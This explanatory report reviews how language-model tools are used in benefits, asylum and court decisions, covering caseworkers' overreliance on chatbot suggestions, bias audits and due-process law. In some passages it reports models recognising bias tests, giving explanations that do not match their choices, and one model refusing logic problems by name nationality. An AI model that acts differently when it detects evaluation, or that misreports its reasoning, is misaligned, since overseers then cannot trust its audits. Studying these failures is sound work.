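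Wrong suggestions also greatly reduced accuracy when the answer depended on the client's circumstances, as with the medical travel costs. On the four questions of this kind, caseworkers were right 33% of the time on their own and only 7% of the time after a wrong suggestion. So when a client's case falls under an exception and the chatbot gets the exception wrong, the caseworker will seldom correct the mistake.

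### Why good suggestions went unused

On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions from a chatbot still got just 65% right, though they would have scored 100% by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' scores began to lag behind the chatbot's when its accuracy reached about 80%, and levelled off when it rose above 90%.

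The gap is large, but it is less certain that scores level off as the chatbot gets more accurate. One of the paper's calculations fits a straight line, in which the caseworker's score rises almost 6 points for every 10 points of chatbot accuracy. Only 17 caseworkers saw suggestions in the middle range of accuracy, too few to tell whether the gains shrink near the top.

Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates afterwards of how many suggestions had been correct had a correlation of 0.04 with the actual number, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot hardly varied with its quality. As a result, they relied too much on a bad chatbot and too little on a good one. If an agency only tells its staff to be more sceptical, they will probably rely less on good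 chatbots as well as bad ones.

Gosciak and colleagues consider unused correct suggestions the much larger problem, since chatbots are improving. That is reasonable if the aim is to maximise correct answers. But a caseworker who replaces her own correct answer with a wrong suggestion harms a client she would otherwise have helped, while ignoring a correct suggestion leaves the client no worse off than before the agency bought the chatbot.

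Outside the experiment, caseworkers normally phrase their own questions and can open a manual or ask a colleague. The suggestions in the experiment included no policy quotations that a caseworker could check. SNAP experts helped pick the most helpful correct suggestions and the most plausible wrong ones, so both the benefit and the harm may be larger than in practice. About 37% of participants failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, but the results were similar without them. One of the five authors works for Nava.

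The participants were also advisers who cover a dozen or more programmes. An official who decides SNAP claims all day knows the rules better and would answer more of the questions correctly on her own. Correct suggestions would therefore help her less than they helped the advisers, and incorrect ones could mislead her on more questions that she would otherwise get right.

### Nava's 14-week pilot

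Nava also tried its chatbot in real work, with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot answered questions about benefit programmes from sources Nava had chosen, and using it was optional. Chen and colleagues report that about 65% of the caseworkers used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined during the pilot. In a survey, 40% of respondents were keen to recommend the chatbot. Its recommendation score was 11, which is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, and implies that about 29% were critics.

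Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists reasons caseworkers didn't use the chatbot. Some ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, preferred official websites or worried that the chatbot's answers relied on outdated rules. It also couldn't list nearby shelters. Skipping the chatbot was sometimes sensible, because a wrong suggestion does the most damage on questions a caseworker can already answer.

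Chen and colleagues' headline result, a 40% improvement in accuracy, comes from the experiment with prepared suggestions, not from the pilot. It appears to be a relative figure, since the average score rose from 49% to about 70%. The pilot's results on caseworkers' burden were inconclusive. Caseworkers used the tool more at organisations that took an active part in training and kept encouraging its use. In Nevada, by contrast, every appeal goes through the referees' tool, so they cannot forget to use it.

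### Reviewing a file with a model's recommendations

Checking a case file is a different task from answering a policy question. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested file checking with 66 law students, who played court staff reviewing debt claims. If a person sued over a debt does not respond, a California court can order payment without a hearing, but its staff must first check the creditor's paperwork, which averages about 55 pages.

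Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each, and decided whether the creditor had met seven requirements. One group worked alone, while the other saw a model's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the file. Students who saw the recommendations were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. On the date of the last payment, which determines whether a debt is too old to enforce, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. The model alone scored 86% on that requirement, so the students were not just copying it.

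For the person being sued, it matters most whether the reviewer finds defects. Students with recommendations found 95% of the cases in which the creditor had asked for more than its original claim allowed, while students without them found 58%. But students with recommendations found fewer of the defects in the evidence for the debtor's address (67% against 75%) and for the balance owed (76% against 82%). Each of these last two differences amounts to only one or two cases, so it may be due to chance.

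The comparison with real courts is more favourable to the model. In a random sample of 100 requests, the court rejected none for failing these requirements, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Where existing review misses almost every defect, an imperfect tool can help a good deal. However, the students worked for only four hours, and overreliance may grow over months of routine use. They also had more than twice as much time per case as some court staff. The team plans a year-long study in the court before any permanent use.

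The largest experiment with officials who decide cases took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. Most judges got JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani law and judgments, and training in how to use it. The rest took a general course on law and technology, and half of them also got the chatbot.

Courts with more judges in the group trained on the chatbot resolved more cases, with an increase of 6.3% a year at a typical court. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the judges were not simply rushing. Judges trained on the chatbot used it about four times as much as those who had access but took only the general course. They also used it more to improve their own text and less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to verify.

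Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether judges notice false statements in the chatbot's answers. The appeal rate measures this indirectly, because losing parties can appeal against a mistake only if they recognise it and can afford to.

### Where the time savings come from

Agencies buy these tools largely to save time, but careful review takes time. Suppose a decision-maker spends 60 minutes reading a file and 30 minutes writing the decision. If a model writes the draft, and she still reads the whole file and spends 10 minutes checking the draft, she saves 20 of the 90 minutes, or 22%. Even if she skipped the check, she would save only a third. If her agency reports that the tool halves the time per case, she must be reading less of the file or reading it faster.

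If a caseworker reads less of the file, she is more likely to miss problems in the draft, especially omissions, which she can notice only if she knows what else the file contains. A well-written draft also gives her little reason to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body, and an examiner said of the rulings they drafted, "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". None of the models passed the written part. Current models would do better, but caseworkers will also read drafts less carefully when they contain fewer mistakes.

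This problem affects both the 23 minutes saved per asylum transcript and Nevada's review times of 10 to 30 minutes per appeal. Neither agency has published how much of the record its staff read when they use the tool. Software could log which pages staff open and for how long, but an open page doesn't prove that anyone read it, and staff may object to the surveillance.

Supporters of summaries reply that a summary can orient a reader without replacing the file. Someone new to a file written by several colleagues over several years may need an hour just to work out the order of events. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) supports this use in child welfare. Practitioners who took part in the research found language models potentially useful for tracing a case through its documents, although the models could not reproduce how caseworkers reach decisions.

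Worledge and colleagues' results also support the reply. Their students saved the most time, and also became more accurate, on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact, such as a date. A reference to the right page can replace that search without weakening the review. It helps less when the decision-maker doesn't know in advance which facts matter, as in an asylum interview. In the SNAP experiment, however, caseworkers took about as long to answer a question with a suggestion as without one.

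### Does human oversight legitimise faulty tools?

According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American AI policy. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks such policies can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight required. They fail to spot the algorithm's mistakes and often override it when it is right.

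Green's larger objection is that these policies make it easier to adopt faulty tools. An agency can answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by pointing to the official who checks it, without fixing the tool or showing that it works. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official, who had little chance of catching the mistake. In a remark quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

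Green would therefore make the agency responsible instead of the individual reviewer. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the tool.

The SNAP experiment supports Green's view of how well people can oversee algorithms, since the caseworkers could not tell how good their chatbot was. Michigan's fraud cases support it too, because the agency later reversed 44% of the findings in which an investigator had taken part. But other evidence shows people and algorithms working well together. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which child protection staff had a risk-prediction tool, not a language model, when they decided which reports to investigate. Children's hospital admissions for injuries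 fell by 21%. The staff did not follow the predictions mechanically, and the researchers estimate that staff and tool together would do better than the tool alone.

These findings are consistent with Green's argument, because a tool can improve results on average even if its users miss most of its mistakes. But they are evidence against treating human review as a formality. The child protection agency could justify its tool with the sort of evidence Green wants, a trial of staff and tool working together. The Home Office and Nevada have so far relied mainly on an official being present.

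### Ways to improve the review

Source references are the easiest improvement to add. Nava's chatbot shows direct quotations from policy documents next to its answers so that caseworkers can verify them, according to Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot*. The court tool also checks quotations automatically. A model first picks out relevant quotations, and ordinary software discards any it can't find in the original file. The model then writes its recommendation using the remaining quotations. This largely prevents invented quotations, but the model can still misinterpret a real one or overlook an important page.

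References also help only people who use them. Gosciak and colleagues point to earlier research that found citations increase users' trust, which is a drawback if the answer is wrong and nobody opens the source. They are now testing whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. They are less hopeful about general warnings, which may also put people off accurate answers. They suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the questions that matter most to a client, such as eligibility.

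An agency could also have officials write down their own view before they see the model's. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that a first draft shapes every later judgement, and that a model's draft is especially persuasive because it looks like a lawyer's work. Martin was writing for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and so has no obvious interest in discouraging their use. After reading the file, the official could record just a provisional outcome and the facts it depends on, then open the model's draft. If the two disagreed, she would have to find out why. In the SNAP experiment, caseworkers answered easy questions correctly 75% of the time alone, but only 30% of the time after a wrong suggestion. Recording a view first might prevent much of this harm, although the experiment did not test it. Because the official would have to read the file first, the tool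 would save time only on writing.

An agency could measure how well its review works by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch, much as Gosciak and colleagues planted wrong suggestions. For example, it could take a closed asylum case, delete one of the claimant's arrests from the summary and put the case in a reviewer's queue. Because the case is closed, the claimant would not suffer if the reviewer missed the error. The agency should plant omissions as well as false statements, and include sound drafts to see how often reviewers reject them.

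If reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted faults, the catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If 15% of live drafts were faulty and reviewers caught those at the same rate, 6% of all cases would go ahead with an unnoticed fault. The agency could compare that figure with the error rate of staff working without the tool, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model or gave reviewers less time.

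## Do these tools treat some groups of people worse?

An overall error rate can hide errors that fall mainly on one group. If 6% of asylum cases go ahead with an unnoticed fault, the rate could be 3% for claimants from one country and 15% for those from another. Tests of older language models found several differences between groups, many of them small. Newer models have mostly shown no differences in tests that change only the name on a file, but a model can also infer who somebody is in other ways.

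### How unequal treatment arises without a rule

A language model can treat groups differently even if no written rule mentions them. Changing a name, country or turn of phrase in the prompt can shift the model's predictions if the alternatives appeared beside different kinds of text in training. This can change the model's answer, or what a summary emphasizes or leaves out.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested what language models associate with a Dutch street dialect. Every model linked the dialect to names that suggest a migration background, and the link was among the strongest in newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Someone who uses the dialect may therefore reveal their background to a model without mentioning it, though the association alone does not show that the model would make worse decisions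 about them.

### The identity-swap test

To look for unequal treatment, researchers usually run the same file through a model twice and change only the person's identity. The method comes from field experiments in which employers received fictitious job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In the formal version, a model is fair to a person if every possible output *y* is equally likely under their real identity *a* and a substituted one *a′*, with all the other facts *x* unchanged:

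P(*y* | *a*, *x*) = P(*y* | *a′*, *x*)

A yes or no answer is easy to compare this way. For summaries, researchers have to compare tone, topics or word counts, and they need many files or repeated runs to separate the effect of identity from chance variation.

### Benefits questions after a real conversation

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether the way a person writes affects the answers they get. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and added the same set of questions to the end of each. The questions on US government benefits gave all the facts needed to decide eligibility, and gender was irrelevant to all of them. Both models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were still less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified than to tell men.

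The average effect was small. In the paper's chart, the shifts on benefits were a few hundredths of a unit of log odds, a scale for yes-or-no outcomes. A shift of 0.05 would lower a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 49%. For salaries, the largest average gap between groups was just over $400.

Kearney and colleagues also report that in some subjects more than half of the questions were "sensitive" to a user's ethnicity or gender. A question counted as sensitive if the probability of a "yes" differed by a statistically significant amount, even if the answer did not change from yes to no. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be significant. The cause is also uncertain, because many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and some users may have stated their identity outright. The models may therefore have responded to what people said as well as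 how they said it.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that placed short biographies before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate, and more often refused to answer or were condescending, when the biography described someone with weak English, little education or a home outside the United States. Many people who depend on benefits or seek asylum fit at least one of these descriptions. All the models in both experiments are now much less capable than the best ones.

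### Care records with the gender changed

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) studied summaries, which are closer to what the Home Office's interview tool produces. He took descriptions of 617 older people's needs, written by social workers in a London borough, and made a second version of each with the gender changed. Two models released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, then summarised both versions at six lengths.

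Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference in tone, topics or wording between men and women. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. The table shows how often some individual words appeared in Gemma's summaries.

| Word | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
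| complex | 105 | 167 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as living alone with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". From the same facts, it described the woman as independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, it named the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid but mentioned only "health complications" for the woman. Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the summaries, including those by two older models, so the differences came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions. A care manager who read only the woman's summary could easily conclude that she needed less help.

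The study did not measure whether anyone received less care. It also left out descriptions longer than 500 words and any that would not make sense if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence. Asylum transcripts can be much longer, and an asylum claim may be based on domestic violence.

Llama 3 passed Rickman's test, but in Kearney and colleagues' experiment a larger version gave women less favourable answers about benefits. An agency therefore can't assume that a model that treats groups equally in one task will do so in another.

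### Refugee summaries and immigration choices

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a test of how models summarise refugee claims for a decision-maker. Each model summarises versions of a case file that differ only in whether they identify the claimant as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The six models include GPT-4o, which reportedly runs the Home Office's tools. The paper gives gaps of 14 to 27 percentage points against Muslims on this task, but it calls its numbers "illustrative placeholders" and its charts "pending experimental replication". The gaps are therefore not findings, although the abstract presents similar figures as results.

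The design also has a weakness, which is that its main measure averages the size of the gap between matched files and ignores the direction. If an unbiased model scored every file either 0.4 or 0.6 at random, half of the pairs would differ by 0.2, and the measure would show a 10-point gap. Mohammad and Sheikh also include a version that keeps the direction, which would average zero in this example.

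Religion can also be relevant to an asylum claim. A Christian and a Muslim from the same country may face different dangers, so a model could be right to recommend different outcomes for them. But if they give the same account, a summary should report the same events for both.

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as US immigration officers. Each model chose one applicant from each of 10,000 invented pairs. The applicants varied in nine attributes, including gender, country of origin, job and English ability. Mao and Zhao compared the models' choices with those people made in an earlier survey that used the same exercise. They report their results as coefficients (*β*). The probability of choosing one applicant over another who is otherwise identical is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*)).

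| Probability of choosing | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man over a woman | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| An Iraqi over an Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| Someone who used an interpreter over a fluent English speaker | 30% | 12% | 12% |

The models favoured women more strongly than people did but, unlike people, did not disfavour Iraqis. They were much harsher on applicants who needed an interpreter. GPT-4 also rejected almost everyone who had once entered the country without permission. Both criteria would count against many refugees, even though neither mentions a nationality or ethnic group.

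The models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. According to GPT-3.5's explanation, gender should not influence the decision, yet its choices favoured women. According to GPT-4's explanation, Iraqis might need "additional scrutiny and security checks", yet its choices favoured them over Indians. An agency therefore cannot audit a model by prompting it to explain its decisions.

The prompt asked which applicant was "better for admission", not whether either had a well-founded fear of persecution, so the exercise was not an asylum decision. Both models are also long out of date.

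### Do newer models do better?

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests in full on the current models, but similar tests have given reassuring results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests concerned job applications, loans and emergency patients, and only the names signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' job shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

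*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reached a similar result with 24 model set-ups and 50 cases written by clinicians. Ratings of pain severity did not differ meaningfully by race or sex. The results for opioid prescriptions were less precise, and in one part of the study they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

Models may recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked an open question about the request's purpose, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked applicants equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference. But a test this obvious reveals little about ordinary use, and the researchers based their ranking results on disguised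 comparisons.

The newer evidence is less reassuring when the facts are unclear. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,800 outputs from 11 models on emergency calls. Bias largely disappeared when a call's urgency was clear, but appeared when the severity was ambiguous. It was largest for religious appearance. Gender bias was stronger in Mandarin, and racial bias was stronger in English. Asylum claims often rest on ambiguous evidence, so testing only clear cases could miss this kind of bias.

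Nationality can also work in a claimant's favour. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) found a "pro-equity bias" in GPT, Gemini and Claude when they chose between people from different countries, though only in English. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), changing the nationality of the names in logic problems moved accuracy by at most 4.7 percentage points in 23 of 29 models. The clear exception was a small DeepSeek model, which refused to answer 46% of the problems with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names.

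Names are probably now a weak test for bias in the best models. Dialect, poor English and an interpreter's phrasing are more realistic signals of a person's background in a benefits or asylum file, but the newer studies of decisions have tested them much less.

### How many cases would the Home Office need?

None of these experiments measured outcomes in a live agency. They kept the case file the same across groups, whereas real claimants also differ in their interpreters, lawyers and documents. An official may correct a model's bias or add to it. An agency has to compare its real decisions across groups to learn the combined effect.

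The Home Office tried to check whether its tools treated some groups worse in its 2024 pilots. For the most common nationality, it found no significant difference in outcomes between decision-makers with and without interview summaries. It also reported similar outcomes across nationalities for the country information tool. But it acknowledged that the summary pilot was too small to test every characteristic.

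If a nationality made up 10% of the cases logged in that pilot, about 33 of its cases would have been handled with the tool and nine or ten without it. If half of such claims normally succeed, the tool would have had to change the grant rate by about 50 percentage points for the pilot to have a good chance of detecting it.

A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each of two groups to detect a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

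*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference to detect | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Grant rate of 50% or 40% | About 380 |
| Grant rate of 50% or 45% | About 1,560 |
| Faulty summaries, 9% or 18% | About 220 |
| Faulty summaries, 9% or 12% | About 1,630 |

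To find out whether the tool lowers one nationality's grant rate from 50% to 45%, the department would need to decide about 1,560 of that nationality's claims with the tool and 1,560 without it. If that nationality makes up a tenth of the caseload, the trial would need about 31,000 cases, or nearly five months of decisions at the recent rate of about 6,500 a month. Showing that the tool lowers one nationality's grant rate by 5 percentage points more than another's would take about twice as many cases from each.

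Differences in the quality of summaries are easier to find. Open Rights Group has asked how the pilot's flawed summaries, 9% of the total, were spread across nationalities and languages. The pilot would have produced only about 30 flawed summaries, too few to answer the question. If specialists checked 220 summaries for each of two nationalities, they would have a good chance of noticing if one had twice the fault rate of the other. After the rollout they checked 203 live summaries, fewer than this comparison would need for a single nationality.

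### Human decisions also vary

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that the existing system is already very unequal. *2024 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates* (Rehaag, 2025) compares members of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board who had decided at least 30 cases. Twenty-five of them accepted every claim they decided in 2024, while one accepted 3.3%.

Some of this spread comes from differences in the claims rather than unfair treatment. The Immigration and Refugee Board (2026) explains that members hear different kinds of claims depending on their region and language, and that some members decide more of the strong claims that the board can accept without a hearing.

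However, differences in the cases members heard do not seem to explain the extremes. Rehaag calculated each member's expected acceptance rate from the countries in their cases. The member who accepted 3.3% had an expected rate of 70.3%. Over 30 cases, chance alone would normally move that rate by about 16 points in either direction, but the gap was 67 points. Members of the appeal division also varied, allowing between 4.8% and 69.1% of the claimants' appeals they decided.

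Human errors can also fall unevenly on groups. In *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, Rehaag (2026) used language models to classify nearly 29,000 published Canadian decisions and checked a sample himself. Among people who claimed asylum more than a year after first entering Canada, refusals were more likely to be overturned if the claim involved gender or sexual orientation. Published decisions are not a random sample, but comparing how often refusals are overturned could also show whether a tool makes more errors for some groups.

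A language model could make decisions more consistent but still treat some groups worse. If a model regularly understates women's injuries, it may do so in every office that uses it, while a harsh official affects only the people whose cases they handle. The Home Office's tools leave the decision to the official, so they would not remove the differences between lenient and harsh officials.

To test fairly whether a tool treats some groups worse, an agency would randomly assign similar claims to officials with and without the tool during the same period. A before-and-after comparison could mistake the effects of changes in policy or caseload for effects of the tool. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that US immigration courts granted asylum in 38.2% of cases in August 2024 but only 19.2% a year later. The agency would then compare grant rates, successful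 appeals and the variation between officials, separately for each group. It would also need independent reviewers to judge a sample of the decisions, because equal grant rates are not evidence of fairness if one group has stronger claims.

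## What does fair procedure require when a model has helped to decide?

People can challenge a wrong decision only if they can find out how the agency reached it. The minimum standards for a fair decision, called due process in the United States and procedural fairness in Britain, give people the right to know the case against them, to answer it, and to have an impartial decision with reasons. Courts developed these standards for human officials, and few have ruled on a decision that a language model helped to write, so lawyers mostly have to reason from older cases.

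### Notice and hearings in American law

New York City used to stop a person's welfare payments before holding a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this violated due process, because a person with no other income might be unable to buy food while they waited. Before stopping payments, the city had to give notice with detailed reasons and hold a hearing where the recipient could present evidence in person and question hostile witnesses. The court also required an impartial decision-maker, who had to state the reason for the decision and indicate the evidence from the hearing that supported it, and who could not rely on other evidence.

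The last requirement matters for a tool like Nevada's, which searches earlier appeals while it drafts a ruling. If a detail from another worker's case got into the draft, the claimant could lose because of evidence she had never heard.

Six years later the Court was less demanding. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the majority found that a hearing afterwards was enough. Judges now weigh three factors to decide how much procedure is due:

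- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work the safeguard would involve.

The majority reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty, and that medical reports were more reliable than disputed testimony. Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge* records that Justices Brennan and Marshall dissented. Brennan pointed out that the Eldridge family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

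Before the agency ended Eldridge's benefits, however, it sent him its provisional conclusion with a summary of the main evidence, and he could see the file and reply. The Court counted this as a safeguard against mistakes. Claimants in Nevada do not appear to get a similar chance to comment on a model's draft.

### The three factors in an unemployment appeal

The warehouse worker in the earlier example, fired after missing three shifts, would get a hearing whether or not a model was used, because federal law requires states to offer one to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. It is unclear whether Nevada must also tell her that a model drafted the ruling, or show her the draft before the referee signs it.

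Her interest is strong because she has no wage. She also has an interest in a quick decision, which the tool may help provide. The second factor is harder to assess because Nevada has not published how often the drafts are wrong or how often referees correct them. But she would quickly notice if a draft had left out her doctor's note.

A court might weigh the benefit of showing claimants the draft before a ruling against the time it takes, and the result would depend on how many errors referees already catch. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model gets 100 of 1,000 drafts wrong and referees catch 60 of them, which leaves 40 wrong rulings. If claimants saw the drafts first, their comments might lead referees to correct half of the 40. If 300 people commented and each comment took ten minutes to read, this would take 50 hours, or two and a half hours for each corrected ruling. That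 is less than the three hours the agency once gave as the average time to write a ruling. But if referees already caught 95 of the 100 wrong drafts, the same work would correct only two or three rulings, at about 20 hours each.

American courts do not normally make agencies circulate drafts, so a claimant would have to persuade a judge that a model's draft differs from a clerk's. It would be easier to win a requirement that the agency disclose in its ruling that a model drafted it, and cite the point in the hearing recording that supports each finding. This would cost very little, so the government would struggle to justify refusing it under the third factor.

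### When a referee adopts an invented fact

Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee relies on a fact the model invented, a court may therefore be unable to overturn the decision.

Nevada law gives claimants slightly more room to challenge the agency's findings than this suggests. Under *NRS 612.530* of the Nevada Revised Statutes, those findings are conclusive only "if supported by evidence" and if there was no fraud. An appeal ruling published by FindLaw explains that Nevada's courts require substantial evidence. If the draft states that the worker admitted she was not ill, but the recording contains no such admission, a court could reject that finding. It could still uphold the refusal if other evidence supported it.

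An omission may be harder to correct than a fabrication. If the model leaves out a doctor's note, an employer's written warning is still genuine evidence of misconduct, so a judge who asks only whether adequate evidence supports the ruling could well uphold it.

A Board of Review hears appeals from the referee before they reach the court, and it can change the referee's findings. But under Nevada's *NRS 612.515*, a party has a right to the Board's review only if the referee reversed or modified the agency's first decision. The agency refused the warehouse worker's claim, so if the referee also refuses it, the Board can decline to hear her case. If the referee ruled for her, her employer would have a right to review. Claimants who lose twice on the same grounds therefore depend heavily on how carefully the referee read the file.

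Matthew Dahl, who studied legal research tools at Yale, told Gizmodo that when a person has edited a model's text, officials or courts may struggle to find out where and why an error arose. Saving the model's original draft alongside the signed ruling would show whether the model or the referee made the mistake, but not why the model made it.

### Benefit formulas that courts rejected

Two American disputes about older software show what courts object to. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged a formula that Idaho used to set their Medicaid care budgets. The state had cut many budgets without adequately explaining why, and at first treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated due process, partly because the formula's results were so unreliable that they were arbitrary. Its designers had discarded much of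 their data as faulty or incomplete.

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. A federal court found that the state's notices did not properly explain such cuts. In a separate case led by Bradley Ledgerwood, a state judge blocked the algorithm in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The litigation also revealed that the software did not account correctly for cerebral palsy.

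The courts in these cases objected to cuts that the people affected could not understand or contest, but they did not forbid software. A language model could easily avoid the most obvious fault by writing every claimant a specific, readable explanation. That explanation might satisfy a judge even if it did not match what had produced the result. Idaho's claimants also had a formula for experts to examine, whereas claimants facing a language model would have to rely on the agency's test results or run their own tests.

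### An opinion on the UK's asylum tools

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is a legal opinion on the Home Office's AI tools for summarising interviews and searching country information. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against these tools, commissioned the opinion and published it in March. Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote it from public information and signed it in February. Their view does not bind the Home Office or a court.

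Their claims vary in strength. Open Rights Group's press release, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, applies the strongest wording to the whole practice. Jackson's chambers describes the tools as "at significant risk of being unlawful" (Doughty Street Chambers' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making*), which is closer to most of the reasoning. The barristers do not think that AI assistance is unlawful in itself. They accept that officials do not appear to be handing their decisions to the tools, and that an official who properly considered the whole transcript and country note would not breach the duty to consider all the evidence.

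**Telling claimants and letting them correct the summary.** The barristers argue most firmly that common law fairness gives claimants a right to know that AI is being used in their case and how, and to receive its output. They say that keeping claimants uninformed is probably unlawful. Among other precedents, they cite *Eisai* (2008), in which the Court of Appeal required the body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service to give a drug company a working version of its economic model. The company had been given only a version it could not run.

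The comparison helps claimants, because a right to comment is of little use to people who can't see the material that needs correcting. But it is inexact, because the economic model was central to the decision on the drug, while the Home Office describes the summary as optional help. In reply to a freedom of information request, the department said it would not tell claimants about the summary because it was an additional aid and the official still had to review the full transcript. That reason holds only if officials always review the transcript, in which case a claimant loses little by not seeing the summary.

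Under the *Tameside* case of 1976, a public body must take reasonable steps to gather the information it needs for a decision. The barristers argue that this duty is heavier in asylum cases, and that the Home Office had to measure both tools' accuracy, bias and effect on the quality of decisions before adopting them. They also think it should have considered alternatives. For example, if the country notes are hard to digest, the department could rewrite them, since it writes them itself.

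The Home Office can answer part of this argument. It ran pilots, and since the opinion it has checked 203 live summaries. Courts also usually give public bodies considerable freedom to decide how much to investigate. The department's case is weaker for the search tool, because its published evaluation measured users' confidence in it rather than counting errors.

**Accurate personal data.** An interview summary contains personal data, often about religion, politics or sexual orientation. The barristers argue that the Home Office breaks UK data protection law if the summaries are inaccurate, or if claimants do not know about them or cannot correct them. The law's immigration exemption applies only where upholding these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control or the investigation of breaches, and the barristers cannot see how correcting a summary would do that.

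They probably go too far in treating any inaccurate summary as a breach, because the law requires only reasonable steps to correct errors. But the right to correction includes having incomplete data completed, which could help a claimant whose summary mentions only one of their two arrests. Claimants can also ask for a copy of their data, although few will ask for a summary they don't know exists.

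**Equality.** British public bodies must give proper thought to how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and religions, and other protected groups. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without trying to establish whether the software was biased, and that the supplier's wish to keep its data secret did not excuse the breach. The Home Office has also refused to describe its model's training data, saying that it is proprietary to the companies that created it. The department may still be able to meet the duty, because it can test the tool's outputs for bias without seeing the training data, but its pilot of the summary tool was too small to do this for every group.

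The barristers could not tell whether the department had met the duty, because it had not published its equality assessment, though an unpublished assessment can still be adequate. They also noted that equality law gives people only limited rights in immigration matters.

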